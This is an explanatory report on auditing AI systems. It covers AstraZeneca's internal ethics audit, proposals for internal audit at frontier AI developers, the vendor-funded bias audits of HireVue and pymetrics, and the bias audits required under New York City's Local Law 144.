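At AstraZeneca, researchers often built their own AI systems and worked with patients' data, so they tended to think of risk as danger to patients. Commercial staff typically used analytics software as a tool for other work, and understood risk in financial or contractual terms. This is the same divide as the one between ethical and reputational risk. An audit that asked both groups to rate their "high-risk" systems would have collected ratings based on two different definitions of risk.

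Mökander and Floridi recommend that auditors use the same procedure everywhere when they compare a system with a law or a fixed rule, but adapt open questions about what could go wrong to each part of the business. The advice is sensible for planning interviews, but it leaves senior managers to work out how to compare a risk to patients with a risk to sales.

AstraZeneca spent more than six months writing its principles and another year introducing them across the business. Even during the audit, the researchers found some groups of staff who did not know about the compliance document.

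The auditors also wanted to know how developers had collected and cleaned each system's training data, but AstraZeneca could not always answer for systems that it had bought or developed with partners. In one meeting, an employee said that a partner held the training data and that attempts to get access had failed. If a company imposes strict rules only on the systems it builds, a team with a controversial project has a reason to buy the system from someone else. Mökander and Floridi therefore want companies to include ethical requirements in their purchasing rules and contracts.

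### Measuring the results, and the cost

AstraZeneca's managers wanted evidence of progress, but ethical principles are hard to turn into figures. Researchers have proposed more than 20 measures of fairness, and some conflict. A target can also distort the behaviour it is supposed to measure, because staff learn to improve the number.

The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair, instead of using yes-or-no checklists. Mökander and Floridi saw the most useful discussions when the company's experts and the auditors argued about how to measure a particular model. They conclude that measures are better for prompting such discussions than for certifying a system as ethical. This approach may suit managers who want to improve a system, but it gives a customer or regulator little to compare with other companies.

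The audit changed some behaviour before the auditors arrived. Managers talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas set up procedures so they would have something to show. Some staff thought the preparations had become too important. One interviewee had to remind colleagues that they were doing the work "to do the right thing" and not because of the audit.

The audit lasted 14 weeks and took around 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. In addition, about four full-time staff coordinated AI governance at the company during 2020 and 2021. This is a lot of staff time for an audit that involved no technical tests, though little for a company with annual revenue of $26 billion. A smaller firm might find it harder to justify.

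Mökander and Floridi studied how the audit worked and did not measure its effect on AstraZeneca's AI systems. They describe what made the audit difficult, but do not report whether any model became fairer or what the auditors concluded about the company. An audit limited to processes can support a claim about how a company manages its systems, but Mökander and Floridi say it cannot establish how systems that learn and change will affect people over time.

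### The case for and against auditing from inside

Internal auditors have access to training data, unfinished versions of a model and the people who built it. In 2020, Raji and colleagues assumed that outside auditors could examine only a system's outputs. Newer arrangements sometimes give outsiders more access, but employees still work inside the company's security systems and know whom to ask.

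Insiders can also act early. An outside auditor often arrives after the release, when the system may already have hurt someone and the company has to repair a product that customers are using. A team that finds the problem during design may only have to revise a plan. Mökander and Floridi cite an estimate that a software bug can cost up to 15 times as much to fix if it is found in testing rather than in design. That estimate may not hold for ethical faults, but changing the default setting on a photo booth is easier before anyone has installed it.

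Early access gives internal auditors more influence over the design than outsiders have. They can propose changes to the product, the documentation or the company's whole development process. They may persuade managers to abandon a system, as Amazon abandoned its hiring algorithm. An outsider can publish a damaging finding but usually has to wait for the company to respond.

The main objection is that internal auditors depend on the organisation they examine. They share its interests, and their careers may suffer if they delay an important launch. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that audits can become "acts of reputation management". They regard internal audits as one part of a wider system of checks, as in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

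SMACTR also creates a conflict of interest when auditors write missing documents or help plan repairs, because they may later have to audit their own work. Auditors from an outside firm can still depend on the company they audit. AstraZeneca's outside auditors worked from projects that the business had selected and documents that its employees provided.

Secrecy makes these weaknesses harder to detect. Confidentiality encourages staff to speak openly, and a report that no competitor will read can describe a fault in detail. But the people affected by the system cannot tell whether the auditors found that fault, or whether managers did anything about it. Raji and colleagues hope that companies will pass some of the documents to outside auditors and users, but the procedure does not require them to.

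### Reporting to the board

The standard response to the objection that internal auditors lack independence is to have them report to the board of directors rather than to the executives whose work they examine. This arrangement is already common at listed companies, banks and public bodies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the developers of the most capable AI models.

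The head of internal audit, often called the chief audit executive, assesses the company's risks and proposes an audit plan, which the board approves. The auditors work separately from the product and safety teams, and their rewards should not depend on a model's release. Someone who recently helped design a safeguard should observe a cooling-off period before auditing it. These rules make it harder for a product manager to keep an awkward system out of the plan or soften a report about it.

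Developers that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have a particular reason to consider audits written for their own managers. The code requires them to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that the company manages systemic risks adequately, but they can choose who does the work.

Gomez and colleagues identify trade-offs in what the auditors cover, who employs them, how often they audit and what they may see.

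The most direct evidence comes from auditing the model itself, for example by checking whether safety tests reveal what it can do. This work needs scarce specialists and can delay a release, and its findings soon go out of date. Auditors can use more familiar methods to check the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring for misuse. Governance reviews cost the least and their findings stay valid longest, but they can miss what happens in practice. The credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers and policies for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach, yet it failed to fix a known weakness that attackers then used. AstraZeneca's audit had the same limitation because it relied on interviews and documents.

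A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside provider or combine the two. Employees know the organisation and can work without sending sensitive information elsewhere, but outsiders may see their audits as "marking one's own homework". An outside provider can start quickly and may look more independent, though less so if it also hopes to sell the company consulting services. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists. Companies can change the balance over time. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audits in 2018, later shared the work with an outside provider and had largely brought it in-house by 2024.

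Auditors usually review high-risk areas once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. That is slow for leading AI developers, which in 2025 were releasing major models about every 110 days. An audit as long as AstraZeneca's would have taken 98 of those days. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual reviews of governance, more frequent checks where risks change quickly, and rapid reviews of six to eight weeks after a serious incident. Automated monitoring could fill some of the gaps, but someone would also have to audit the monitoring software. Every additional check takes time from the engineers and safety staff who answer the auditors' questions.

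Giving auditors access can create security risks. Organisation charts and policies carry little risk if they leak, but they show only what the company intends to do. Interviews and incident records can reveal that staff do not follow written procedures, as audits found at Boeing in connection with its 737 MAX aircraft. To test a model thoroughly, auditors may need its weights or detailed logs, which would be dangerous if they leaked. A developer can let auditors examine these in a secure environment or for a limited time. If it refuses access, the auditors should state that they can give only limited assurance.

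A reporting line to the board makes auditors less dependent on executives, but the board is still part of the organisation under audit. Directors who think mainly about the company's losses may give the benefits system as low a priority as the managers did. Independence is also harder to preserve in a fast-moving company run by its founders, a point Gomez and colleagues take from earlier work by Jonas Schuett. The report can also remain secret, because a board has no general duty to show it to customers or people a system has harmed.

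Gomez and colleagues base their proposals on professional standards and experience in other industries. They did not study internal auditors at AI companies, and they are mainly concerned with catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. The reporting line would work the same way for an audit of bias or privacy, but the board would have to include those subjects in the audit plan.

### How much AI work internal auditors do

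Recent surveys suggest that internal auditors take AI seriously but give it less attention than the risk they see in it would justify. For *Risk in Focus 2026/27*, the Chartered IIA, a professional body for internal auditors, asked 797 senior auditors from the UK and the rest of Europe to compare 16 kinds of risk. They ranked "digital disruption", a category that includes new technology and AI, second for both importance and severity. It came eighth for the time and effort auditors spent on it, 12th for the adequacy of audit coverage and last for how mature companies' management of the risk was.

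The category had also ranked eighth for effort a year earlier, up from tenth, according to IFACI's *Risk in Focus 2026* (2025). It had therefore risen from third to second as a risk while its rank for effort stayed the same. Respondents to the latest survey ranked it first for expected increases in coverage. Worldwide, the share of audit leaders who put digital disruption among their five most time-consuming areas rose by seven percentage points, according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Risk in Focus Global Summary*.

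None of these figures shows how often auditors examine AI ethics, because an auditor who reviews a new payroll system and one who tests a hiring tool for bias could both count their work as digital disruption. In its report, the Chartered IIA urges audit leaders to check whether their AI work covers ethics, data quality and outside suppliers, or only project delivery and IT controls. KPMG's *2026 Nordic Internal Audit Survey* (2026) lists AI ethics among the concerns raising expectations of internal auditors, which is evidence of demand, not of completed audits. Reputation, a separate category in the European survey, ranked only 13th for audit effort and last for increases in coverage. Concern about reputation may lead companies to hire outside ethics auditors, but it does not seem to drive most internal audit work.

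Many departments would struggle to do more. Only 28% of audit leaders surveyed by AuditBoard were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively, though AuditBoard sells audit software and so has an interest in finding a shortage of skills. More departments are also losing staff. In a survey of 373 North American audit leaders, reported in Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card*, 18% had lost staff in 2025, up from 11% the year before and close to the 19% recorded in 2009 during the financial crisis.

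A more basic obstacle is that many organisations have no criteria to audit against. Radical Compliance's *Internal Audit in Tumultuous Times* notes that 63% of AuditBoard's respondents said their organisations had no formal statement of how much AI risk they would accept, or no governance framework for AI. AstraZeneca's auditors could ask whether staff had followed the company's principles, but in an organisation without written principles, internal auditors must first persuade managers to set some.

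## Vendor-funded audits of the hiring tools HireVue and pymetrics

Hiring-software vendors have a reason to publish audits that most firms would keep private, because employers want to know whether a tool could lead them to discriminate. In 2020 two US vendors, HireVue and pymetrics, each paid outsiders to audit part of its software, and they published the results in early 2021. HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book critical of algorithms. pymetrics hired computer scientists at Northeastern University. Both audits used the four-fifths rule as a criterion, but the auditors gathered very different evidence.

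### ORCAA's audit of HireVue

HireVue's software scored applicants on recorded video interviews and psychometric games. In April and May 2020, ORCAA examined one use of it, a set of ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the software scored each candidate in eight areas, such as communication and adaptability, and ranked the candidates. Those at the top advanced to an in-person interview, those at the bottom were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

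ORCAA left out HireVue's custom assessments, which predict results the client chooses, such as sales. It also considered accuracy only where it affected fairness, by asking whether the software's scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. Software could match a reviewer's ratings of "adaptability" perfectly and still predict job performance poorly.

Much of the audit consisted of interviews in which ORCAA asked stakeholders, "How could this fail, and what would that mean for you?" The stakeholders included HireVue's staff, one of its clients, a researcher on AI fairness, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA then set out the stakeholders and their concerns on a grid it calls an ethical matrix, and worked with HireVue to identify the concerns that could make the tool fail or be a "dealbreaker" for someone. ORCAA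 consulted more widely than most of the auditors interviewed by Schiff and colleagues.

Through the interviews, HireVue found a problem that a test of pass rates could have missed. Its software set aside about 5% of videos for a human reviewer because they contained too little speech to score. The share differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know." HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often candidates went to a reviewer. ORCAA gives no figures for how those candidates then scored, so it is unclear whether the change helped them.

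Other concerns remained open. HireVue had compared native and non-native English speakers but had not yet studied regional accents. It had suggestive evidence that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment partway through, but no data on people who gave up before starting.

ORCAA's main conclusion was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reported, however, that ORCAA had not examined the software's code or training data. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told The Markup that the company had not restricted ORCAA's access and that the auditors had chosen to focus on how the algorithm affected people. The finding on bias therefore rests on HireVue's account of its own tests. ORCAA acknowledged in its report that it also relied on HireVue's word about which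 remedies the company had carried out.

### What HireVue told the public

In its press release of 12 January, HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA's conclusion and called the audited assessment "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business, and that it had encouraged HireVue to choose a challenging one. The press release also changed the start of the quotation from "The assessments" to "[HireVue] assessments", which a hurried reader could take to mean all HireVue assessments, although the next sentence identified the early-career assessment. Zuloaga defended the choice to The Markup, saying the use case was representative because it overlapped substantially with the assessments most HireVue candidates take.

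Readers who wanted to check the press release against the eight-page report first had to sign a legal agreement, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit. By April 2022, visitors to HireVue's website could download the full report, as HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022) noted.

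### The end of facial analysis

HireVue announced on the same day that it had stopped building facial analysis into new assessments. Headlines such as Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) linked the two announcements, but the company had decided to stop before the audit.

Facial analysis had become a growing embarrassment for HireVue. In 2019 an executive at the company said it could account for 10% to 30% of a candidate's score. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, an ethics adviser, resigned from one of the company's boards. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, accusing HireVue of falsely denying that it used facial recognition (EPIC, *In re HireVue*).

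HireVue gave two accounts of why it was phasing out facial data. Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, credited research showing that facial data added little once the software could analyse language well. Kevin Parker, the chief executive, told VentureBeat that the decision followed bad press as well as an internal review, which found too little benefit "to justify the concern it was causing". Together, these accounts suggest that reputational risk helped to end a practice that critics considered unethical. ORCAA recorded that the phase-out had begun but was incomplete, because older models kept their facial features until their annual review.

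### Northeastern's audit of pymetrics

Employers that used pymetrics had applicants play 12 online games designed to measure traits such as risk tolerance. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to find applicants who played like the employer's high performers, usually a group of 50 to 100 people. Before release, it ran the model on a separate "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and gender. If the model failed the four-fifths rule, a data scientist retrained or abandoned it.

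The company claimed that every model it released had passed this check. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Northeastern team tested that claim in the summer of 2020. The auditors agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule as a measure of fairness or test for bias against combined groups such as Black women. pymetrics had wanted to explore combined groups, but choosing a less accurate model to protect groups that regulators did not recognise might have exposed it to legal disputes. The auditors also did not examine whether the games predicted job performance, or how pymetrics checked its models after release.

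Within those limits, the auditors had extensive access. pymetrics gave them source code and the working files for seven completed client projects, including the full data for one. The company picked five of the seven at random. The auditors did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned to run.

| Question | What the auditors did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Read the source code | Yes, for two gender groups and five racial or ethnic groups |
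| Do the models use race or gender as inputs? | Checked the training data | No |
| Could bad data from a client get a biased model past the check? | Fed the system manipulated data | Every attempt failed |
| Could an employee release a biased model? | Reviewed the release procedure | The software would allow it, but a checklist of over 100 questions and a second data scientist made it difficult |
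| Could the way pymetrics fills in missing data hide bias? | Retested one model using other methods | Some groups had more missing data, but the model still passed at normal cut-offs |

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, subject to the limits they had set out. They assumed that the company had acted in good faith and given them the code it used, though they watched an employee build and release a model. They could not establish whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for a particular job. pymetrics' promise to retest models on real applicants and withdraw any that failed somewhat reassured the auditors, but they had not audited the retesting.

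### Contract terms

The Northeastern team had doubts about taking pymetrics' money. Payment would make readers question their objectivity, but if only free audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and graduate students might end up working unpaid. They accepted the money as a grant to the university, which pymetrics paid in full before it saw the findings, so the company could not withhold payment over a bad result. An auditor who hoped for more work might still have a reason to please the company.

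The contract made only source code, data and internal manuals confidential. The auditors could publish anything else, including damaging results, after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix a problem privately. The company could review drafts, but the auditors had the final say. Christo Wilson, who led the team, also signed a promise not to work for pymetrics' competitors. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson links to these agreements and the budget, so outsiders can check the terms. ORCAA's report, by comparison, gives neither the fee nor the terms of its contract.

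Four pymetrics employees co-authored the academic paper, which is one reason researchers objected in their open letter to calling the work a third-party audit. According to the paper, the employees helped with the background, design and discussion but did not alter the methods or results. Wilson, Mislove and their fellow auditors alone wrote the earlier report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. One section of that report, on how pymetrics trains its models, is blacked out at the company's request.

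pymetrics' publicity was closer to its auditors' findings than HireVue's, but it still went beyond them. In Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Frida Polli of pymetrics describes the audit as a way to ensure that the company's tests did not have a disparate impact by race or gender. The auditors had checked the procedure for building models and had not measured what happened to real applicants.

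### The charge of audit-washing

VentureBeat reported that Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, accused HireVue of mischaracterising its audit and of being more interested in "favorable press than legitimate introspection". Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the AI monitoring company Arthur, told The Markup that ORCAA's analysis was thoughtful but that HireVue had undermined the whole field by turning the analysis into marketing. HireVue replied that it had released the report and named the specific use that ORCAA examined.

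Part of ORCAA's defence is in the report, where the firm warns that the audit was not comprehensive and credits HireVue for volunteering when most companies do nothing. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, told VentureBeat that complaints about how HireVue released the results should be seen in light of the lack of legal standards. O'Neil says the most common reason she fails to get a job is that a company's lawyers tell her it would lose "plausible deniability" if an audit found a problem it could not fix. Harsh criticism of the few companies that do publish could make the others even more reluctant.

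Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* accepts that the HireVue audit was slightly more open than a purely private review, but argues that under proper standards it might count only as a case study. It also notes that academics with other sources of income did the more thorough audit, while ORCAA depended on clients for its income. Two cases are too few to establish that the auditors' sources of income explain the difference in thoroughness.

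A narrow audit is better than none for anyone who reads its limits, and ORCAA's questions prompted HireVue to look at the short-answer problem. But an employer who saw only the press release would have trusted the product more with little more reason to. The charge of audit-washing is therefore stronger against HireVue's publicity than against ORCAA's report.

### What happened to pymetrics' applicants

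In May 2026, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) made the limits of the more rigorous audit clearer. It analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all jobs combined, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black candidates and 58.3% from white candidates, an impact ratio of about 0.90. pymetrics had published a similar combined analysis and found no cause for concern.

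Combined figures can hide bias in individual jobs. Suppose a vendor screens 100 Black and 100 white applicants for each of two jobs:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 | 60 | 1.00 (most-selected group) |
| Finance | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Both combined | 110 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 0.92 |

The finance job fails the four-fifths rule, but the combined figure passes easily. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data failed the rule for Black applicants, with a gap too large to attribute to chance. Black candidates sent 26% of their applications to these positions. If pymetrics had recommended them at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of those applications would have advanced.

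These figures, like any failure of the four-fifths rule, do not prove that an employer broke the law. Many of the employers were also outside North America, and most applicants had not stated their race.

The results do not contradict what the Northeastern team found in the code, because a model can pass on the bias group and fail on real applicants if the two groups play the games differently. The auditors had warned about this possibility. But they also wrote in their report to pymetrics that the company's process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule", which turned out to be wrong for many real applicants.

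Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, had expected pymetrics to be an example of good practice. She told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that buyers tend to take an audit's findings at face value.

pymetrics had supplied the data itself, under an agreement that let it remove only confidential information from the researchers' drafts. The agreement also barred each side from using the other's name in publicity without written consent. A term like that makes it harder for a vendor to turn research into advertising. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that lawmakers consider requiring access for researchers.

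### Newer products and newer audits

The 2020 audits describe software that both companies have since changed or added to. HireVue also commissioned a separate review of its psychological methods, dated October 2020, which HireVue (2021) later posted online. In January 2023, auditors began checking HireVue's algorithms under New York City's hiring law, and the company said they would cover race and gender in combination, which the pymetrics audit had excluded. HireVue acquired Modern Hire, another hiring-technology company, the same year. It now also sells an AI interviewer, which HireVue's *Speed without science is a liability* promotes with the claim that the future belongs to the "most defensible systems".

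Applicants who want to challenge a result must go to the employer because, according to HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025), the platform does not make recruitment decisions. An employer that relied on the vendor's audit when it bought the tool may struggle to explain a particular score.

pymetrics changed hands in August 2022 and now belongs to Harver, which did not respond when Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, asked about the new findings. A white paper by pymetrics (2023) on Harver's website claims that the company removes bias from every algorithm, and compares an AI audit to the safety tests on a new car. In July 2025 the audit firm BABL AI examined Harver's Soft Skills Platform under the New York law. The public document containing BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) opens by telling readers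 that the findings indicate compliance with the audit requirements, "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". A company can meet a legal requirement to have an audit without its tool being fair, so this wording, like HireVue's in 2021, promises more than the audit can support.

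## New York City's public bias audits of hiring tools

HireVue and pymetrics chose to publish their audits. New York City tried to require employers to publish audit results for the hiring tools they use. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024).

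Laurie Cumbo, the council member who sponsored the law, wanted to curb unjust hiring and promote equality. The law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be and relies on publicity instead. In theory, applicants read the audit results and avoid employers whose tools look biased, and those employers then demand fairer software from their vendors.

### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or a ranking, and that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, interprets that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer does one of the following:

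- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgment.

Whether the law covers a tool depends on how an employer uses it as well as on what it does. If an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in its decisions, an interview 35% and a written test 25%, the law applies. A second employer that uses the same software but gives the interview 40% and the score 35% needs no audit, as long as it never lets the score overrule other evidence.

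*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) examined the 46 public comments on the final draft of the department's rules. Civil society groups wanted to delete the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Companies that sold or used the tools wanted to keep it, and it stayed. Some of the auditors interviewed for the paper said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

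The law places the duties on employers and employment agencies, even though most rent their software from a vendor. A city can regulate employers within its borders, but few vendors are based there. The law covers jobs in New York City and remote jobs attached to an office in the city.

### What an employer has to do

An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must not have a financial stake in the employer or the outcome of the audit, but the employer can pay the fee, so these are commissioned auditors. The city does not license or accredit auditors.

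The employer then posts a summary of the results in the employment section of its website. It must also notify applicants that it uses an automated tool. According to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, the notice covers the qualifications and characteristics that the tool evaluates, the type and source of its data, how long the employer keeps the data, and how to request another process or an accommodation. The employer has to provide another process only if some other law requires it, for example because of a disability.

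Violations carry a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day. The law does not specify whether an employer commits one violation per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement, so the possible cost of ignoring it is unclear. Applicants cannot sue under the law.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating it. Other discrimination laws still apply, however, and a federal investigator or an applicant's lawyer would look for evidence like a low ratio.

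### How the auditor measures bias

The required calculation depends on whether the tool selects applicants or scores them. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates:

selection rate = applicants selected from a group ÷ all applicants from that group

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median, which is the score that divides the whole sample in half, and calculates:

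scoring rate = applicants from a group who score above the median ÷ all applicants scored from that group

In both cases, the auditor uses these rates to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The pymetrics audit had left out these combinations. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, a full audit contains 23 ratios. The auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

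The scoring rate can hide a large disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.48 ÷ 0.52 = 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, then 14% of men and 6% of women advance. The impact ratio for interviews is 0.06 ÷ 0.14 = 0.43, while the published audit reports 0.92.

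The rules also do not specify what the auditor should test. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor could examine the tool alone, the whole hiring process, or part of that process. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.9 may be part of a process whose overall ratio is far lower, because recruiters also make choices before and after they use the tool.

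### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. Auditors must report how many people they left out for this reason, but they do not have to estimate how including them might change the result.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selected 10 of them.

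| If the 40 unknown applicants are… | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| left out, as in the published audit | 50 of 100 (50%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 0.84 |
| all women | 50 of 100 (50%) | 52 of 140 (37%) | 0.74 |
| all men | 60 of 140 (43%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 0.98 |
| half women and half men, with 5 of each selected | 55 of 120 (46%) | 47 of 120 (39%) | 0.85 |

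The true ratio might be almost equal or well below four-fifths, and someone who reads only the 0.84 would not know this.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) applied similar reasoning to every real audit the team could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, as one report can cover several tools or jobs. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. In several, far more applicants had missing information than complete information.

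The published summaries do not normally give the number of unknown applicants whom the tool selected, so Gerchick and colleagues calculated the widest possible range. For any group:

selected ÷ (applied + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all of them, and the upper limit assumes that it selected all of them. For the women in the example, the selection rate could be from 30% (42 ÷ 140) to 59% (82 ÷ 140). If the rate for men stays at 50%, the impact ratio is between 0.60 and 1.17.

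Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 on this basis. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because the people who decline to answer are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. They recommend that auditors publish such ranges and report how the tool treated applicants who gave no demographic information.

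### Whose data the audits use

Ideally, an auditor would test a tool on applicants to the employer that posts the audit. The rules allow two substitutes, and with either one, the published figures may not reflect that employer's hiring.

One substitute is pooled data, which the auditor combines from several employers that use the same tool. This makes sense for a small employer with few applicants. But employers set different cut-off scores and recruit for different jobs, so a pooled ratio may describe none of them accurately. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report, and they note that it could be almost none. They found what seemed to be the same results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all for HireVue tools. Pooling could explain this, but the reports did not make the reason clear.

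An auditor may also use test data, which do not come from real use of the tool, if there are too few real records for a statistically sound audit. The published summary must explain why the auditor used test data and where the data came from. Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data, 16% used test data, and 9% did not make the source clear. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Applicants cannot learn from either result how the tool treats real people.

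Many reports also omitted basic facts. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it, and in 62% they could not find the type of job. They found an impact ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, which should be impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate. In most of these cases, auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

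Employers and vendors still drew confident conclusions from these reports. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor awarded a "pass" in audits where demographic information was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The law sets no pass mark, so auditors who award a pass have to choose their own threshold.

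### How many results fall below four-fifths

Despite these gaps, many of the published results look poor. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex. When they treated each type of comparison as a separate set of results, 23% of the sets contained a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those, the tool favoured white applicants over a non-white group by enough to fail the rule. The others showed no clear pattern.

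An earlier study by Wright and colleagues had more favourable results. It examined 13 different reports in late 2023 and found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. The newer study covered more reports and also counted differently. An audit with 22 good ratios and one bad one counts as a problem in the newer study but adds only one low ratio to the earlier study's total. An audit with that many ratios can easily include a low one by chance, particularly for a small group, so the 53% does not estimate how many tools discriminate.

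Audit results can also omit small groups. Wright and colleagues found that auditors had left out 20% of the impact ratios because the group made up less than 2% of the applicants. Most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups. Leaving them out avoids publishing unreliable figures, but people from those groups learn nothing about how the tools treat them.

### Null compliance

Very few employers have published bias audits. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black found results from only five companies, as reported in *NYC AI Audit Law*. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants, according to an industry report they cite, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

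Wright and colleagues tested how hard the information was for applicants to find. In October and November 2023, they asked 155 Cornell University students to search the websites of 391 employers, along with the employers' LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask whether they had missed anything.

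Eighteen employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to applicants, but only 11 had posted both. Some of the 18 had posted the same report from a shared vendor, so there were 13 different reports. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

The researchers found no posted audit for about 95% of employers, but the study cannot establish how many of these employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring tool at all, may use one that it considers exempt, or may be waiting for an auditor. It may also have hidden its report in an obscure part of the website, or commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which an outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but not that it hasn't. Of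 the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The results may not hold for shops or warehouses, because Wright and colleagues drew their sample mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, who usually go into professional jobs. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants. The search also took place only a few months after enforcement began.

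Even so, the students' experience suggests that applicants are unlikely to use the information. They searched an average of 17 pages for the notice and 19 for the audit report, often without success. The documents they found rarely explained what an impact ratio was, or even that a lower one meant a larger disparity. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

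Even an applicant who understood the report could not compare the tool with human reviewers, because employers do not have to publish selection rates for them. Someone who avoids a tool with a ratio of 0.75 might end up with a more biased recruiter. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers also report on the alternative to the tool.

### What the auditors experienced

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most liked the law's aims but did not think it worked well. Their accounts help explain the gaps in the published reports.

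Auditors often had trouble getting data. The law requires the employer to commission the audit, but the vendor often holds the data and has no duty to share it. Some vendors refused because they wanted to protect trade secrets, or cited non-disclosure agreements with their clients. One auditor said they had to be "aggressive" with a vendor to get enough data for a proper audit.

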